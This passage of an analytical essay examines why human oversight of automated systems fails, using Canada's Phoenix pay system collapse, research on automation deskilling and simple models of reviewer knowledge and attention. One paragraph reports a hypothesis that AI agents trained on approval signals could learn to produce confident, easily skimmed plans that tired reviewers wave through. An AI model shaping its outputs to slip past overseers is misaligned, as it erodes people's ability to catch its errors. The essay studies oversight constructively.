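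Assimilation is a poor substitute for oversight because a firm can run every payment through a system that gets many of them wrong. Some surveys use outcomes even further from catching errors. For example, Mayeh, Ramayah and Popa, in *The Role of Absorptive Capacity in the Usage of a Complex Information System*, related absorptive capacity to people's intention to use ERP systems in Iran. The concept is popular in this field, and *A literature analysis of the use of Absorptive Capacity construct in IS research* drew on 52 journals. But these surveys do not show whether knowledgeable buyers catch more faults.

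Buyers who lack know-how usually hire consultants and hope to learn from them. *Consultant competence trust doesn't pay off, but benevolent trust does!* reports on 80 matched pairs of consultants and client specialists in enterprise system projects. Consultants passed on knowledge more successfully when clients trusted their goodwill, but trust in their competence did not have the expected benefit, perhaps because clients who are sure the consultant knows best see less need to learn the system. The same attitude toward an AI agent that is usually right could weaken oversight.

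### The people who knew how to pay 290,000 employees

In 2009 the Canadian government began replacing the 40-year-old system that paid its 290,000 employees. *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2018) describes two linked projects. One moved the pay work of 46 departments and agencies to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. The other gave all 101 departments and agencies new software called Phoenix, which IBM adapted from a commercial package. Public Services and Procurement Canada ran both projects, and three of its executives were responsible for delivering Phoenix.

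Until then, each department had its own pay advisors, who processed pay, answered employees' questions and corrected errors. Their work was unusually complicated. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017), the government had more than 80,000 pay rules because of its more than 105 collective agreements and other employment contracts. The government planned to replace about 1,200 pay advisor positions with 460 advisors and 90 support staff in Miramichi. Most of the expected savings of 70 million Canadian dollars a year depended on this cut.

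The experienced advisors began to leave before anyone knew whether Phoenix worked. This account comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Lessons Learned from the Transformation of Pay Administration Initiative* (2018), an independent study by the consultancy Goss Gilroy based mainly on interviews and workshops with people involved in the project. More than 700 advisors received notice in October 2014, sixteen months before the launch. Many started looking for other jobs, which caused a shortage, and others chose not to move to Miramichi. The government had no formal process for passing on their knowledge, although a newcomer could need several years to master the work.

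Few people besides the advisors understood how complicated the work was. Goss Gilroy heard that some project executives had dismissed concerns by describing the project as "replacing a giant calculator". If that description were right, the software would hold all the important knowledge, advisors would only type figures into it, and the government could safely manage with fewer of them.

Before the move to Miramichi, each pay advisor handled an average of 184 employees' files. The department expected this to rise to 200 after the move and then to 400 with Phoenix. By July 2015, it knew that advisors in Miramichi could handle only about 150 each, which the auditors attribute largely to a lack of training and experience. The 460 advisors could therefore manage about 69,000 files, but they already had 92,000, and the executives then gave them another 92,000. To keep up, each advisor would have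 had to become about 2.7 times as productive, using software that was new to all of them.

Those figures were a simple measure of results, and the executives didn't need to understand payroll to see the problem in them. They had the figures seven months before the launch, but they neither hired more advisors nor lowered the target. It is hard to explain that inaction by a lack of domain knowledge alone.

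### What the tests left out

Other warnings did require some knowledge of payroll. In the spring of 2012, IBM estimated that Phoenix would cost $274 million to build and launch, but the government had approved $155 million. The executives cut the project to fit the budget instead of asking for more money. Working with IBM, they removed or postponed more than 100 functions.

One of these functions processed retroactive pay, such as extra pay for weeks in which an employee had already stood in for a manager. Goss Gilroy reports that more than half of the government's pay transactions took effect at least 60 days in the past. An experienced advisor would have known that the function was part of ordinary work, and that without it people would have to do much more by hand. The executives did not reconsider the planned savings after removing the function.

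The department ran over 16,000 test scripts, which showed that Phoenix could process most pay transactions, but not how it would handle late or faulty data from personnel systems or employees with several pay problems at once. Six departments helped with the final tests but usually did not try the most complex kinds of pay. Like the coding agent's work in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, Phoenix could pass many checks and still fail in cases they did not cover.

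The Office of the Auditor General of Canada reviewed 111 of the 984 functions that the department had planned to include at launch. Thirty were missing. Of the other 81, a fifth had failed their tests, and the department had not retested them.

A report issued a month before the launch listed 69 outstanding defects, 19 of them major. For most, the temporary solution was for a pay advisor to work around the problem. The launch plan depended on skilled advisors just as the government was getting rid of them. A manager who saw only a list of defects with a solution beside each one might have been reassured. To judge those solutions, the manager would have needed to know how much time and skill each workaround took and how many people in Miramichi could do it.

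Phoenix was also supposed to be piloted in one department while the old system continued to pay that department's staff. The executives cancelled the pilot in June 2015 because the software was unstable and had major defects, and because they could not reschedule it without delaying the launch. Eight months later, they began to introduce Phoenix across the government.

Several people involved also told Goss Gilroy that the department lacked the capacity or ability to properly do the testing, training and communications it had kept responsibility for. The private firms on the project had experience with similar changes elsewhere, but the department mostly used them to supply staff or carry out its specifications, and did not encourage them to question the plan. Making so little use of available outside knowledge is close to what Cohen and Levinthal mean by low absorptive capacity.

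### Who could have stopped the launch

Several groups saw serious problems before the February 2016 launch, but those who saw them most clearly could not stop it. The table shows what each group knew and what it could do, according to the auditors.

| Group | What it knew or heard before the launch | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Departments and agencies | Their personnel data did not match the data in Phoenix, and hundreds of employees might receive the wrong pay or none | Report concerns, though their heads had no seat on the oversight committees |
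| Gartner, a consultancy hired by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat | Phoenix might not pay people accurately because testing was incomplete | Recommend a gradual launch, with the old system running in parallel |
| The three Phoenix executives | Major defects, missing functions, security risks and slow work in Miramichi | Delay the launch or go ahead |
| The Deputy Minister, the department's most senior official | The executives' assurance that everything was ready | Question the executives and seek independent advice |

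The Deputy Minister was responsible for ensuring proper oversight of the Phoenix project but heard about its progress only from its executives. Phoenix executives, or people who reported to them, chaired ten of the project's eleven committees. The department's files mentioned four planned internal audits, but its internal auditors carried out none. Tiwana and Keil's distinction between attempted and realised control fits this project well, because the committees gave the Deputy Minister no independent source of information.

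The department hired an outside firm, S.i. Systems, to assess whether Phoenix was ready. The executives helped write the interview questions and approved the list of interviewees, all of whom worked on the project. The reviewers concluded that the launch could go ahead on schedule, even though they had significant concerns about security, future upgrades and the lack of tested contingency plans. A reader who knew something about software might have noticed that the findings did not support the conclusion, which on its own gave no reason to worry.

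The department's dashboards had a similar defect. In February 2016 they showed that departments and agencies were ready, although the checklists behind the dashboards described significant problems. The department could not explain to the auditors how it had calculated some of the measures or what data supported them.

In late January, just before a briefing for more than 30 deputy ministers and their associates, 14 departments and agencies told the project team that they had significant concerns. Officials at the briefing said they had resolved the problems or had procedures to deal with them. They also warned that a delay would leave too little money and too few pay advisors to keep the old system running. On 18 February the executives told their own Deputy Minister that everything was ready, without mentioning the defects or Gartner's findings.

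Phoenix began paying employees of 34 departments and agencies on 24 February, and the other 67 joined in April. The auditors found no written record of the decision to proceed. The contingency plan was completed less than two weeks before the launch and dealt mostly with a complete breakdown. All but one of its scenarios kept Phoenix running while staff fixed the problem, so even someone who recognised that the system was miscalculating pay had no prepared way to stop using it.

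### An approval step without access

After the launch, departments and agencies still had to review and authorise their employees' pay before the government issued it, which should have let people with local knowledge catch mistakes. But entering certain data while Phoenix was calculating pay caused errors, so Public Services and Procurement Canada restricted access at those times. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found in 2017 that departments could not always see the pay they were supposed to check. Sometimes they learned only at the last minute when the system would be available, and had to do the review in the evening or at the weekend.

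This oversight was nominal even where the reviewers were experts, as it would be if the wholesaler's experienced clerk could not open the receipt.

In the auditors' sample, about 30 per cent of employees had a mistake in their pay in April 2016, and 51 per cent had one a year later. By June 2017 the government owed $228 million to 51,000 people it had underpaid, while 59,000 people it had overpaid owed it $295 million. The departments that used the Miramichi centre had 494,500 pay requests outstanding, about five times as many as before the launch.

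Public Services and Procurement Canada took four months to recognise that there were serious pay problems and about another year to understand them better. It first blamed many of them on staff who did not know how and when to enter information. The department had added about 200 custom programs to Phoenix to handle the government's pay rules and connect it to personnel systems. It decided it had to analyse all of them to find the software's own errors, but had analysed six by June 2017. Employees' complaints had made it easy to recognise that pay was wrong, but diagnosing the cause required knowledge of both the software and the pay rules.

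In 2012 the government had avoided asking for an extra $119 million. By 2017 it expected to spend $540 million over three years on repairs and to add or reassign nearly 1,400 staff, more than the 1,200 positions it had cut. The Global Payroll Association's *Report into Phoenix payroll disaster ten years on* (2026) cites a calculation by a union, the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada, that the government has spent nearly $5 billion on Phoenix's failures since 2017. The union has an interest because it represents people whom Phoenix paid wrongly, but even the government's 2017 estimate was more than four times the $119 million it had avoided requesting.

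### Ignorance, deadlines and bad news

The official explanations include both ignorance and poor incentives. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada concluded that the executives did not understand the importance of the warnings, and questioned whether they grasped the extent of the problems. Goss Gilroy likewise thought the project failed mainly because the government underestimated its complexity. Both conclusions support the idea that a buyer must understand the work to judge a system that will take it over.

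The executives knew about the defects, the missing functions and the cancelled pilot. The auditors say the executives put the budget and the schedule ahead of whether the system worked. Goss Gilroy describes a tendency to keep bad news out of briefings. Project officials said they had not asked for more time or money because they did not think they would get it, although other projects had asked and received it.

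The staff cuts added to the pressure. The advisors' notices took effect on 1 April 2016, and postponing them would have broken provisions the government had negotiated with the unions. An exception was possible but needed a decision at the highest level. The government had promised the savings early, which made it much harder to wait for a working system.

More knowledge might therefore not have changed the decision. An executive who fully understood retroactive pay could still have launched Phoenix to avoid reporting a delay. The pressure to meet deadlines may also have contributed to the executives' ignorance, since it gave them little reason to look for problems. The inquiries can't separate these explanations, because they examined a single project in which inexperience, deadlines and filtered information occurred together.

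Better knowledge among senior officials would probably have helped most with the briefings. A Deputy Minister who knew how pay advisors worked might have asked who would carry out all the workarounds. Asking that question requires some knowledge of the work, but much less expertise than testing the software.

### Departments that kept their experts

To show that knowledge made a difference, we would need to compare organisations that had it with organisations that did not. Phoenix nearly provided such a comparison. All the departments and agencies used the same software, but 46 lost their pay advisors to the Miramichi centre, while the other 55 kept about 800 advisors and entered their own data.

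The 55 departments and agencies that kept their own pay advisors did not clearly do better. In 2017 the Office of the Auditor General of Canada examined how seven departments and agencies, including two of the 55, supplied pay information. All seven had significant difficulty sending timely and accurate information to Phoenix, and the share of employees with pay errors rose across the government. In-house advisors evidently could not make up for software that lacked important functions. They may still have reduced errors or corrected them faster, but the government had no complete count of outstanding requests for the 55, and the auditors did not publish separate error rates for the two groups.

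Correctional Service Canada was one of two agencies that avoided some of the trouble by using their own systems. It employs more than 7,000 correctional officers, who work shifts at 43 institutions under complicated rules that Phoenix could not process automatically. The agency worked with Public Services and Procurement Canada to adapt its existing shift system so that the system could send data to Phoenix. It could do this because it still had a working system and people who understood the rules well enough to adapt it.

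Statistics Canada came closer to refusing Phoenix when it paid temporary staff for the 2016 census through its existing system. The auditors list this among departments' responses to pay problems, but they do not explain who made the decision or what they knew. The case shows that keeping an alternative made refusal possible, but it is only weak evidence that expertise led to the decision.

The best evidence that in-house knowledge can catch a problem comes from the departments' own checklists. In January 2016 their staff compared personnel records with the data in Phoenix and reported that the two did not match. An organisation with enough in-house knowledge to specify, judge and refuse other people's work is sometimes called an intelligent customer. These departments could judge the work and recognised the danger in time, but they had no power to refuse it.

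Canada could also have learned from Queensland Health, an Australian government department that introduced a payroll system for 78,000 employees in March 2010, fifteen months before Canada signed its contract with IBM. Significant errors soon appeared. Within four months, Queensland Health had a comprehensive plan and a clear structure for carrying it out, whereas Canada still lacked such a structure after sixteen months. Even so, Queensland Health's recovery cost more than 1.2 billion Canadian dollars, and the department was still dealing with some of the problems eight years later. Managing the problems well after launch apparently did not make up for failing to find the faults beforehand.

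Canada is now replacing Phoenix with another commercial system, Dayforce. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government’s new pay system* (2026) warns that errors could move into Dayforce from Phoenix, which still had over 233,000 pay transactions outstanding in September 2025. In January 2026 the department cut about three years from the schedule for moving everyone to Dayforce, partly to avoid the cost of running two systems at once. The preliminary cost estimate is more than $4.2 billion, which the Office says leaves out important transition costs.

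PIPSC's *Government moves forward with Dayforce* reports that a feasibility study rated the government's ability to operate the new system as "insufficient". This is worrying after a decade of experience with Phoenix, and suggests that a costly failure does not automatically give an organisation the knowledge it lacked. But this time the assessment came before the launch, so the government has a chance to improve that ability.

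### From payroll software to AI agents

Phoenix calculated pay from rules that people had written into it. If such a system gets a nurse's shift pay wrong, it will generally make the same mistake for every nurse with the same hours and contract, so one complaint can reveal many errors and one correction can prevent them all. An AI agent chooses its own steps, so it may match one invoice correctly and then match a very similar one to an old receipt. A successful test is weaker evidence of what an agent will do next than it is for a system like Phoenix, and correcting one mistake may not prevent another like it.

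The difference is smaller for the overseer than it sounds. Pay advisors told the Office of the Auditor General of Canada that they could not predict how Phoenix would process a request and often did not know why it had rejected one. A system with 80,000 rules and 200 custom programs can be completely consistent and still baffle its users. Given enough time and expertise, the advisors could at least have traced a wrong payment to a particular rule. A deployer usually can't do that with an agent, because nobody wrote its behaviour down as a list of rules.

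Enterprise systems also change slowly. Canada spent seven years on its pay project, which gave people many chances to notice that it was going wrong. The department did not plan for upgrades to the commercial package inside Phoenix, although the supplier expected to stop supporting that version in 2018. By contrast, the developer of an AI agent can change the model several times a year, and the deployer's staff may have to learn its weaknesses again each time.

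Payroll errors are easy to notice. Each government employee had a reason to check their own pay, and those whose wages did not arrive complained at once. An agent's errors may not affect anyone who is both able and willing to report them. For instance, the supplier that the wholesaler overpaid by £8,000 might not notice the error or might delay reporting it. The department took four months to recognise problems that thousands of people could see in their bank accounts, so a firm could plausibly take much longer to notice a defect that nobody reports.

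Some of Phoenix's mistakes would be easy to repeat with agents, because they don't depend on whether the software follows fixed rules. A firm might promise savings from an agent before testing it on difficult cases, give layoff notices to the people who know those cases, and then rely on them for whatever the agent can't handle. It might also treat a dashboard or a supplier's assurance as proof that the agent is ready.

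Agents do make it cheaper to run a new system alongside the old one and compare their results. Gartner recommended this for the Phoenix pay system, but it would have been expensive for a government with 290,000 employees. The wholesaler could let the agent process a month's invoices without releasing any money while the clerk paid them as usual. In April, she would have held the invoice for the valves while the agent was ready to pay it. The wholesaler would have to make this comparison before it counted her salary as a saving, because it would need her knowledge to find the error.

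## How automation wears away the knowledge that supervision needs

The wholesaler's experienced clerk learned how its suppliers deliver by paying their bills. Once an agent pays the bills, she has fewer chances to learn such things or to remember them. Using an agent may therefore erode the knowledge that a firm needs to supervise it, even if no employees leave.

### Bainbridge's irony

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants. She observed that designers who consider human operators unreliable automate whatever they can. This leaves the operators with the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and they must also watch the system and take over when it fails.

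Operators of automated plants usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation, but they have spent the previous months watching. Experienced operators can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while beginners overshoot and have to correct themselves. After a long spell of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner and may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy adjustment.

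Bainbridge makes a similar argument about knowledge, which applies even to work that doesn't depend on timing, such as an accounts clerk's. People more easily recall what they use often, and knowledge of how a process behaves "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness". Classroom teaching without practice achieves little because trainees have no framework that gives the material meaning.

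Cohen and Levinthal explain learning in a way close to this. If absorptive capacity is often a by-product of ordinary work, as they argue, a firm that hands the work to an agent may lose that capacity too. Its managers might not notice the loss, because the firm never had a budget for learning details such as the valve supplier's practice of shipping in instalments.

Former manual operators supervised many of the automated plants of Bainbridge's day, and she also feared that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

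### A model of the stock

A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose we could measure a firm's knowledge of a task as a single number. Next year's knowledge is what survives of this year's, plus what people learn by doing the work:

K₁ = (1 − d) × K₀ + g × s

- K₀ is the firm's knowledge this year, and K₁ is its knowledge next year.
- d is the share of knowledge that the firm loses each year, through forgetting or because people leave.
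- g is what people learn in a year if they do all the work themselves.
- s is the share of the work that they do.

Suppose the wholesaler's accounts staff start with 100 units of knowledge and lose 20 per cent of what they have each year. If they do all the work, they regain 20 units a year and their knowledge stays at 100. If an agent takes over four fifths of the work, they regain only 4 units a year. The table also shows new staff who start with no knowledge of the task.

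| Staff and share of work done by hand | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Heading for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, all | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Experienced, half | 100 | 90 | 82 | 76 | 70 | 66 | 50 |
| Experienced, a fifth | 100 | 84 | 71 | 61 | 53 | 46 | 20 |
| New, all | 0 | 20 | 36 | 49 | 59 | 67 | 100 |
| New, a fifth | 0 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 20 |

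After five years with the agent, the experienced staff have lost more than half their knowledge, but they still know over three times as much as colleagues hired when the agent was introduced. This is what Bainbridge meant by riding on old skills. Oversight could look adequate for years and then deteriorate sharply when the experienced staff retire.

The loss rate affects how fast the stock falls. With a loss rate of 5 per cent, and 5 units regained from doing all the work, the experienced staff would still have 82 units after five years. That stock would keep falling towards 20, because in this model the end point depends only on how much of the work people do.

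A stock of 46 does not mean that staff catch 46 per cent of errors. Some of the lost knowledge may be useless for supervision. For example, a clerk who can no longer type ledger entries quickly can still judge whether a receipt supports a payment.

### How quickly firms forget

Economists call a manufacturer's loss of production experience over time organisational forgetting, and they have tried to estimate its rate. The best-known estimates come from American shipyards in the Second World War, which learned to build Liberty cargo ships much faster as they built more of them. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple concluded in 1990 that the yards lost between 15 and 25 per cent of their knowledge a month, according to *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an essay that quotes the researcher César Hidalgo. At the lower rate, a yard that stopped building ships would lose 86 per cent of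 its knowledge in a year.

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, later used National Archives records to control for changes in what the yards were building. He found that the rates were much smaller than these estimates and "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's estimate as 3 to 6 per cent a month, or roughly 30 to 50 per cent a year. The model's 20 per cent is therefore a reasonable guess, but the shipyard data aren't enough to confirm it.

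Aircraft production provides a second case. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard analyses the labour hours Lockheed spent on each of the 250 L-1011 airliners it built between 1970 and 1984. The 112th aircraft took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Hours per aircraft then rose, even though Lockheed's total production experience kept growing. Output had varied between 4 and 42 planes a year, and Benkard finds support for the idea that Lockheed lost experience when it cut production. New versions of the aircraft also set Lockheed back, because experience with one version only partly carried over to another.

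Benkard points out that a firm can lose knowledge even if none of its workers forget anything. Lockheed laid people off when orders fell and often couldn't rehire them. Under union seniority rules, filling a single vacancy could also move as many as ten workers into jobs they had to learn. A deployer that cuts staff when it introduces an agent, as Canada did before launching Phoenix, could therefore lose knowledge faster than one whose staff only get less practice.

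These studies measured how efficiently firms built ships and planes. A workforce could become slower at assembling an aircraft without becoming worse at noticing a badly fitted part, so the studies are only indirect evidence about oversight.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The most discussed evidence that experienced people lose skill after working with AI comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting these growths in late 2021. The centres then used the system on some days but not on others.

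Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the AI system was introduced with those performed without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. Differences in the patients' age and sex did not explain the fall.

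Other researchers have questioned whether the AI caused it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects several published criticisms: the two groups of patients differed, nobody reported how long the doctors spent looking, and other measures of detection did not fall significantly. The average number of adenomas found per patient did fall by a fifth and only just missed statistical significance, which weakens the last criticism, but the doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), notes that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may simply have been busier.

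The detection rate also seems to have fallen too fast for forgetting to be the cause. At the model's loss rate, doctors who stopped doing colonoscopies altogether would lose about 5 per cent of their knowledge in three months. These doctors did almost half of their procedures without AI, yet their detection rate fell by about 21 per cent. They may have got used to the system pointing things out and looked less carefully without it.

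A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
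|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the AI differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since those doctors were still using AI on other days. A temporary effect would reassure a firm that plans to remove its agent, but the wholesaler's clerks would be more like the Polish doctors, because they would supervise their agent every day. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have come to rely on it.

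In both countries, the doctors still examined patients themselves, and the AI only highlighted possible findings on the screen. An agent that matches invoices takes over the whole task, so a clerk would lose much more practice than these doctors did. Neither study shows what effect that would have.

### Who learns the work next

Knowledge can also decline because nobody replaces it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes using existing skills from forming new ones, and argues that data from AI products mostly capture use. Data from Anthropic's 400,000 coding sessions, for example, did not show whether anyone was acquiring the expertise that helped in those sessions.

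In a 2026 randomised trial, Anthropic asked 52 software developers, most of them junior, to write code with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant. In a quiz shortly afterwards, the developers with AI averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill most relevant to oversight. The developers with AI finished about two minutes faster, but this difference was not statistically significant.

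Developers without AI ran into more errors, and Anthropic suspects they learned from fixing them. The trial can't show whether the gap would last, and participants knew they should work as quickly as possible. Random assignment still makes the trial better evidence of cause and effect than the Polish study, but the trial concerns learning a new skill rather than losing an old one.

Other learning experiments had broadly similar results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone, and people asked more often when help cost them less. But people chose whether to ask, so the weaker solvers may have asked more. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD review in which several studies found that generative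 AI improved people's work while they had it but gave them no advantage afterwards.

Most of the workplace evidence is self-reported. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Some described losing the incidental learning that comes from solving a problem by hand. An engineer who tracks down a difficult bug learns how the system works by reading a lot of code unrelated to it, whereas Claude goes straight to the problem. Anthropic calls this a "paradox of supervision" because supervising Claude takes the coding skills that people may lose by using it.

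Senior engineers also said that junior colleagues asked them fewer questions. That could reduce what the company learns, even if Claude answers every junior well, because seniors would hear less about what confuses their colleagues. But some engineers thought they were learning faster, and one who admitted losing skills expected to recover them if necessary. The engineers were volunteers whose employer knew who they were, and nobody tested their skills.

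Recruiters, whose work is closer to the wholesaler's, make similar complaints. In *Resume-ing Control* (2026), many described reluctance or difficulty in doing tasks by hand, and one said of reading résumés, "I'm not going to read that." A recruiter who never reads résumés gets no practice at judging them, even if the reason is reluctance rather than inability.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

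In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate work to an agent get less practice at looking for evidence and questioning assumptions. As a result, they become worse at both, lose track of what the agent is doing and approve its actions too readily, partly because repeated approvals tire them.

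Mitchell and colleagues add that the agents may then adapt to poor oversight. Developers often train AI systems on signs of user approval. If tired reviewers approve any plan that is confident and easy to skim, training could lead agents to produce more such plans, which would make later reviewers even less careful.

The paper is a position paper with no new measurements. Its evidence includes self-reports and an experiment in which people who used a language model to write essays showed less brain connectivity. It also relies on the interviews with developers by Dhanorkar and colleagues, including Passi. The interviewers did not compare the same developers over time, so the developers may always have taken the shortcuts they described.

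Nobody seems to have tracked the overseers of working agents for months or years and compared how many errors they caught at the start and at the end. Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands comes fairly close, because testers refused fewer of them late in a session. But a tired tester may recover by the next morning, while rest will not restore a clerk's forgotten knowledge of how suppliers deliver. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility and do not show that it has happened.

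The slogan also leaves the cause unclear. Most of the evidence concerns people who let an AI do the work, whether or not they were overseeing it. If skills fade for lack of practice, reviewers could keep them by doing some of the work by hand. If reviewing itself erodes skills, for instance by encouraging people to accept whatever looks plausible, reviewers would also need time away from reviewing.

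Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. Their reply explains why overseeing an agent is harder than using a search engine, but not why people would fail to learn how. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* is more cautious, weighing the Polish study, the experience of aviation and some small or correlational findings against a large body of research on earlier technologies that points the other way.

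### Learning by reviewing

The model assumes that people learn only by doing the work, but they may also learn by checking it. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, for example, did better after seeing their first results. A clerk who investigates why an agent chose an old receipt might learn about both the supplier and the agent.

How people use the AI seems to matter. In Anthropic's trial, developers who had the assistant write code and then asked it questions about that code averaged 86 per cent on the quiz. Those who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65 per cent, and those who delegated everything averaged 39 per cent. The groups had two, seven and four people respectively, and the developers chose their own approach, so the figures are suggestive at best.

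The evidence from students is somewhat better. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) describes a study in which students who practised with an ordinary version of GPT-4 scored 17 per cent lower on later exams taken without it. Students whose version gave hints but no direct answers showed no such decline. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI detection had better quality measures in their later colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors.

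A firm can't easily tell whether its employees use AI to replace practice or to support it. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, a study of 10,419 users of a programming contest website, Yao (2026) argues that both kinds of use can produce the same work. The difference would appear only when the programmers had to work without AI.

The model can include learning from review. Suppose again that people do a fifth of the work and check the rest.

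| What people learn by checking a piece of work, compared with doing it | Knowledge after five years | Heading for |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46 | 20 |
| A quarter as much | 60 | 40 |
| Half as much | 73 | 60 |
| As much | 100 | 100 |

Nobody has measured which row is realistic. Cohen and Levinthal cite research showing that people remember material better the more effort they put into processing it, which suggests that the clerk learns more from an investigation than from a quick click on "approve". She also learns from a wrong approval only if she finds out about it, which is Bainbridge's point about feedback. As agents improve, she will see fewer mistakes to learn from, much as Bainbridge's operators got plenty of practice only if alarms were frequent.

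Firms may also use agents to do more work. Anthropic's staff estimated that 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. If the agent let the wholesaler handle twice as many invoices, and clerks still matched a fifth of them by hand, the clerks would do two fifths as much matching as they did before the agent was introduced. Even if they learned nothing from review, their knowledge would move towards 40 instead of 20.

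Knowledge increases only when the firm learns more in a year than it loses. After five years of doing a fifth of the work, the experienced staff have a knowledge stock of 46 units and lose about 9 a year. If they went back to doing half the work, they would gain 10 units in the first year, which would raise their stock only to 47. If they did all of it, they would reach 57. These estimates are probably optimistic, since the model assumes that people with little knowledge learn as fast as experts do. If learning is cumulative, rebuilding will be slower, and a firm that waits too long may approach lockout.

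### Keeping some of the work manual

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that was impractical, having them practise on a simulator. Because nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, she wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that firms move people between assisted and unassisted work.

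Some workers have chosen to do work themselves that automation could do. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. Running it manually would have kept the operators in practice. One engineer at Anthropic occasionally solves a problem without Claude, even when Claude could easily solve it, to maintain their skills. Neither account measures whether this worked.

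The Polish centres provide a rough, unintended test of whether regular manual work preserves skill. They switched the AI off on certain days for research, so the doctors did 47 per cent of their colonoscopies without it, far more manual work than most deployers would tolerate. Their unassisted detection rate still fell. If the AI caused that fall, keeping a large share of manual work is not enough to prevent one. If the cause was instead a heavier workload or a different mix of patients, the study doesn't show whether manual work helps.

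The wholesaler could have its clerks match invoices by hand for one week in five. In the model, the experienced clerk's knowledge would still fall towards 20 with that change alone, so it would matter which invoices she handled. Invoices from suppliers that have just changed how they deliver would probably teach her more than another month of identical orders.

New clerks may need the easy invoices as well. One of Anthropic's engineers worried about skipping the simple problems that prepare people for harder ones. In the model, a new clerk who matched every invoice by hand would have 36 units of knowledge after two years, while one who worked alongside the agent would have 13 after five years. Training her by hand would delay some of the wholesaler's savings, and the agent would probably have matched most of those invoices correctly.

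## Limits other than knowledge

The wholesaler could keep its experienced clerk in practice and still pay for the missing valves. She might have four hundred approvals to make that day, or a screen that shows the receipt's date only after pages of the agent's notes. She might spot the problem but have no authority to hold the payment, or a manager who judges her by how quickly she clears the queue. Any of these could make her approval a formality, however much she knows. If they cause most failures of oversight, a firm's prior knowledge matters much less than its workload and rules.

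### Three chances multiplied together

An overseer catches an error only if she examines the wrong action, recognises that it is wrong and then stops or corrects it:

chance of catching an error = chance of looking × chance of recognising it × chance of acting

Each chance is conditional on the previous step succeeding, so the chance of recognising an error applies only to errors the reviewer has looked at. The table shows the calculation for four reviewers, using invented numbers.

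| Reviewer | Looks | Recognises | Acts | Catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed novice | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| Rushed expert | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Unhurried novice | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| Unhurried expert | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.49 |

A rushed expert catches fewer errors than an unhurried novice, even though the expert is three times as good at recognising them. Expertise triples the number of errors caught whether or not reviewers are rushed, but that means only 7 more in every 100 when they are rushed, compared with 32 more when they have time. Extra time also helps the expert much more than the novice. A firm that trains its reviewers but leaves them overloaded will gain little from the training, because reviewers who look at only a fifth of the errors cannot catch more than a fifth.

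The chance of looking depends not only on time but also on whether the reviewer picks the actions that are wrong, and an expert may have a good idea which those are. Suppose the rushed expert can check only a fifth of the payments but picks them so well that they include half of the errors. Her chance of looking is then 0.5, and she catches 27 errors in 100, many more than the unhurried novice does. In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, most of the people who missed a silent defect had done some extra checking but had not tested for the right problem.

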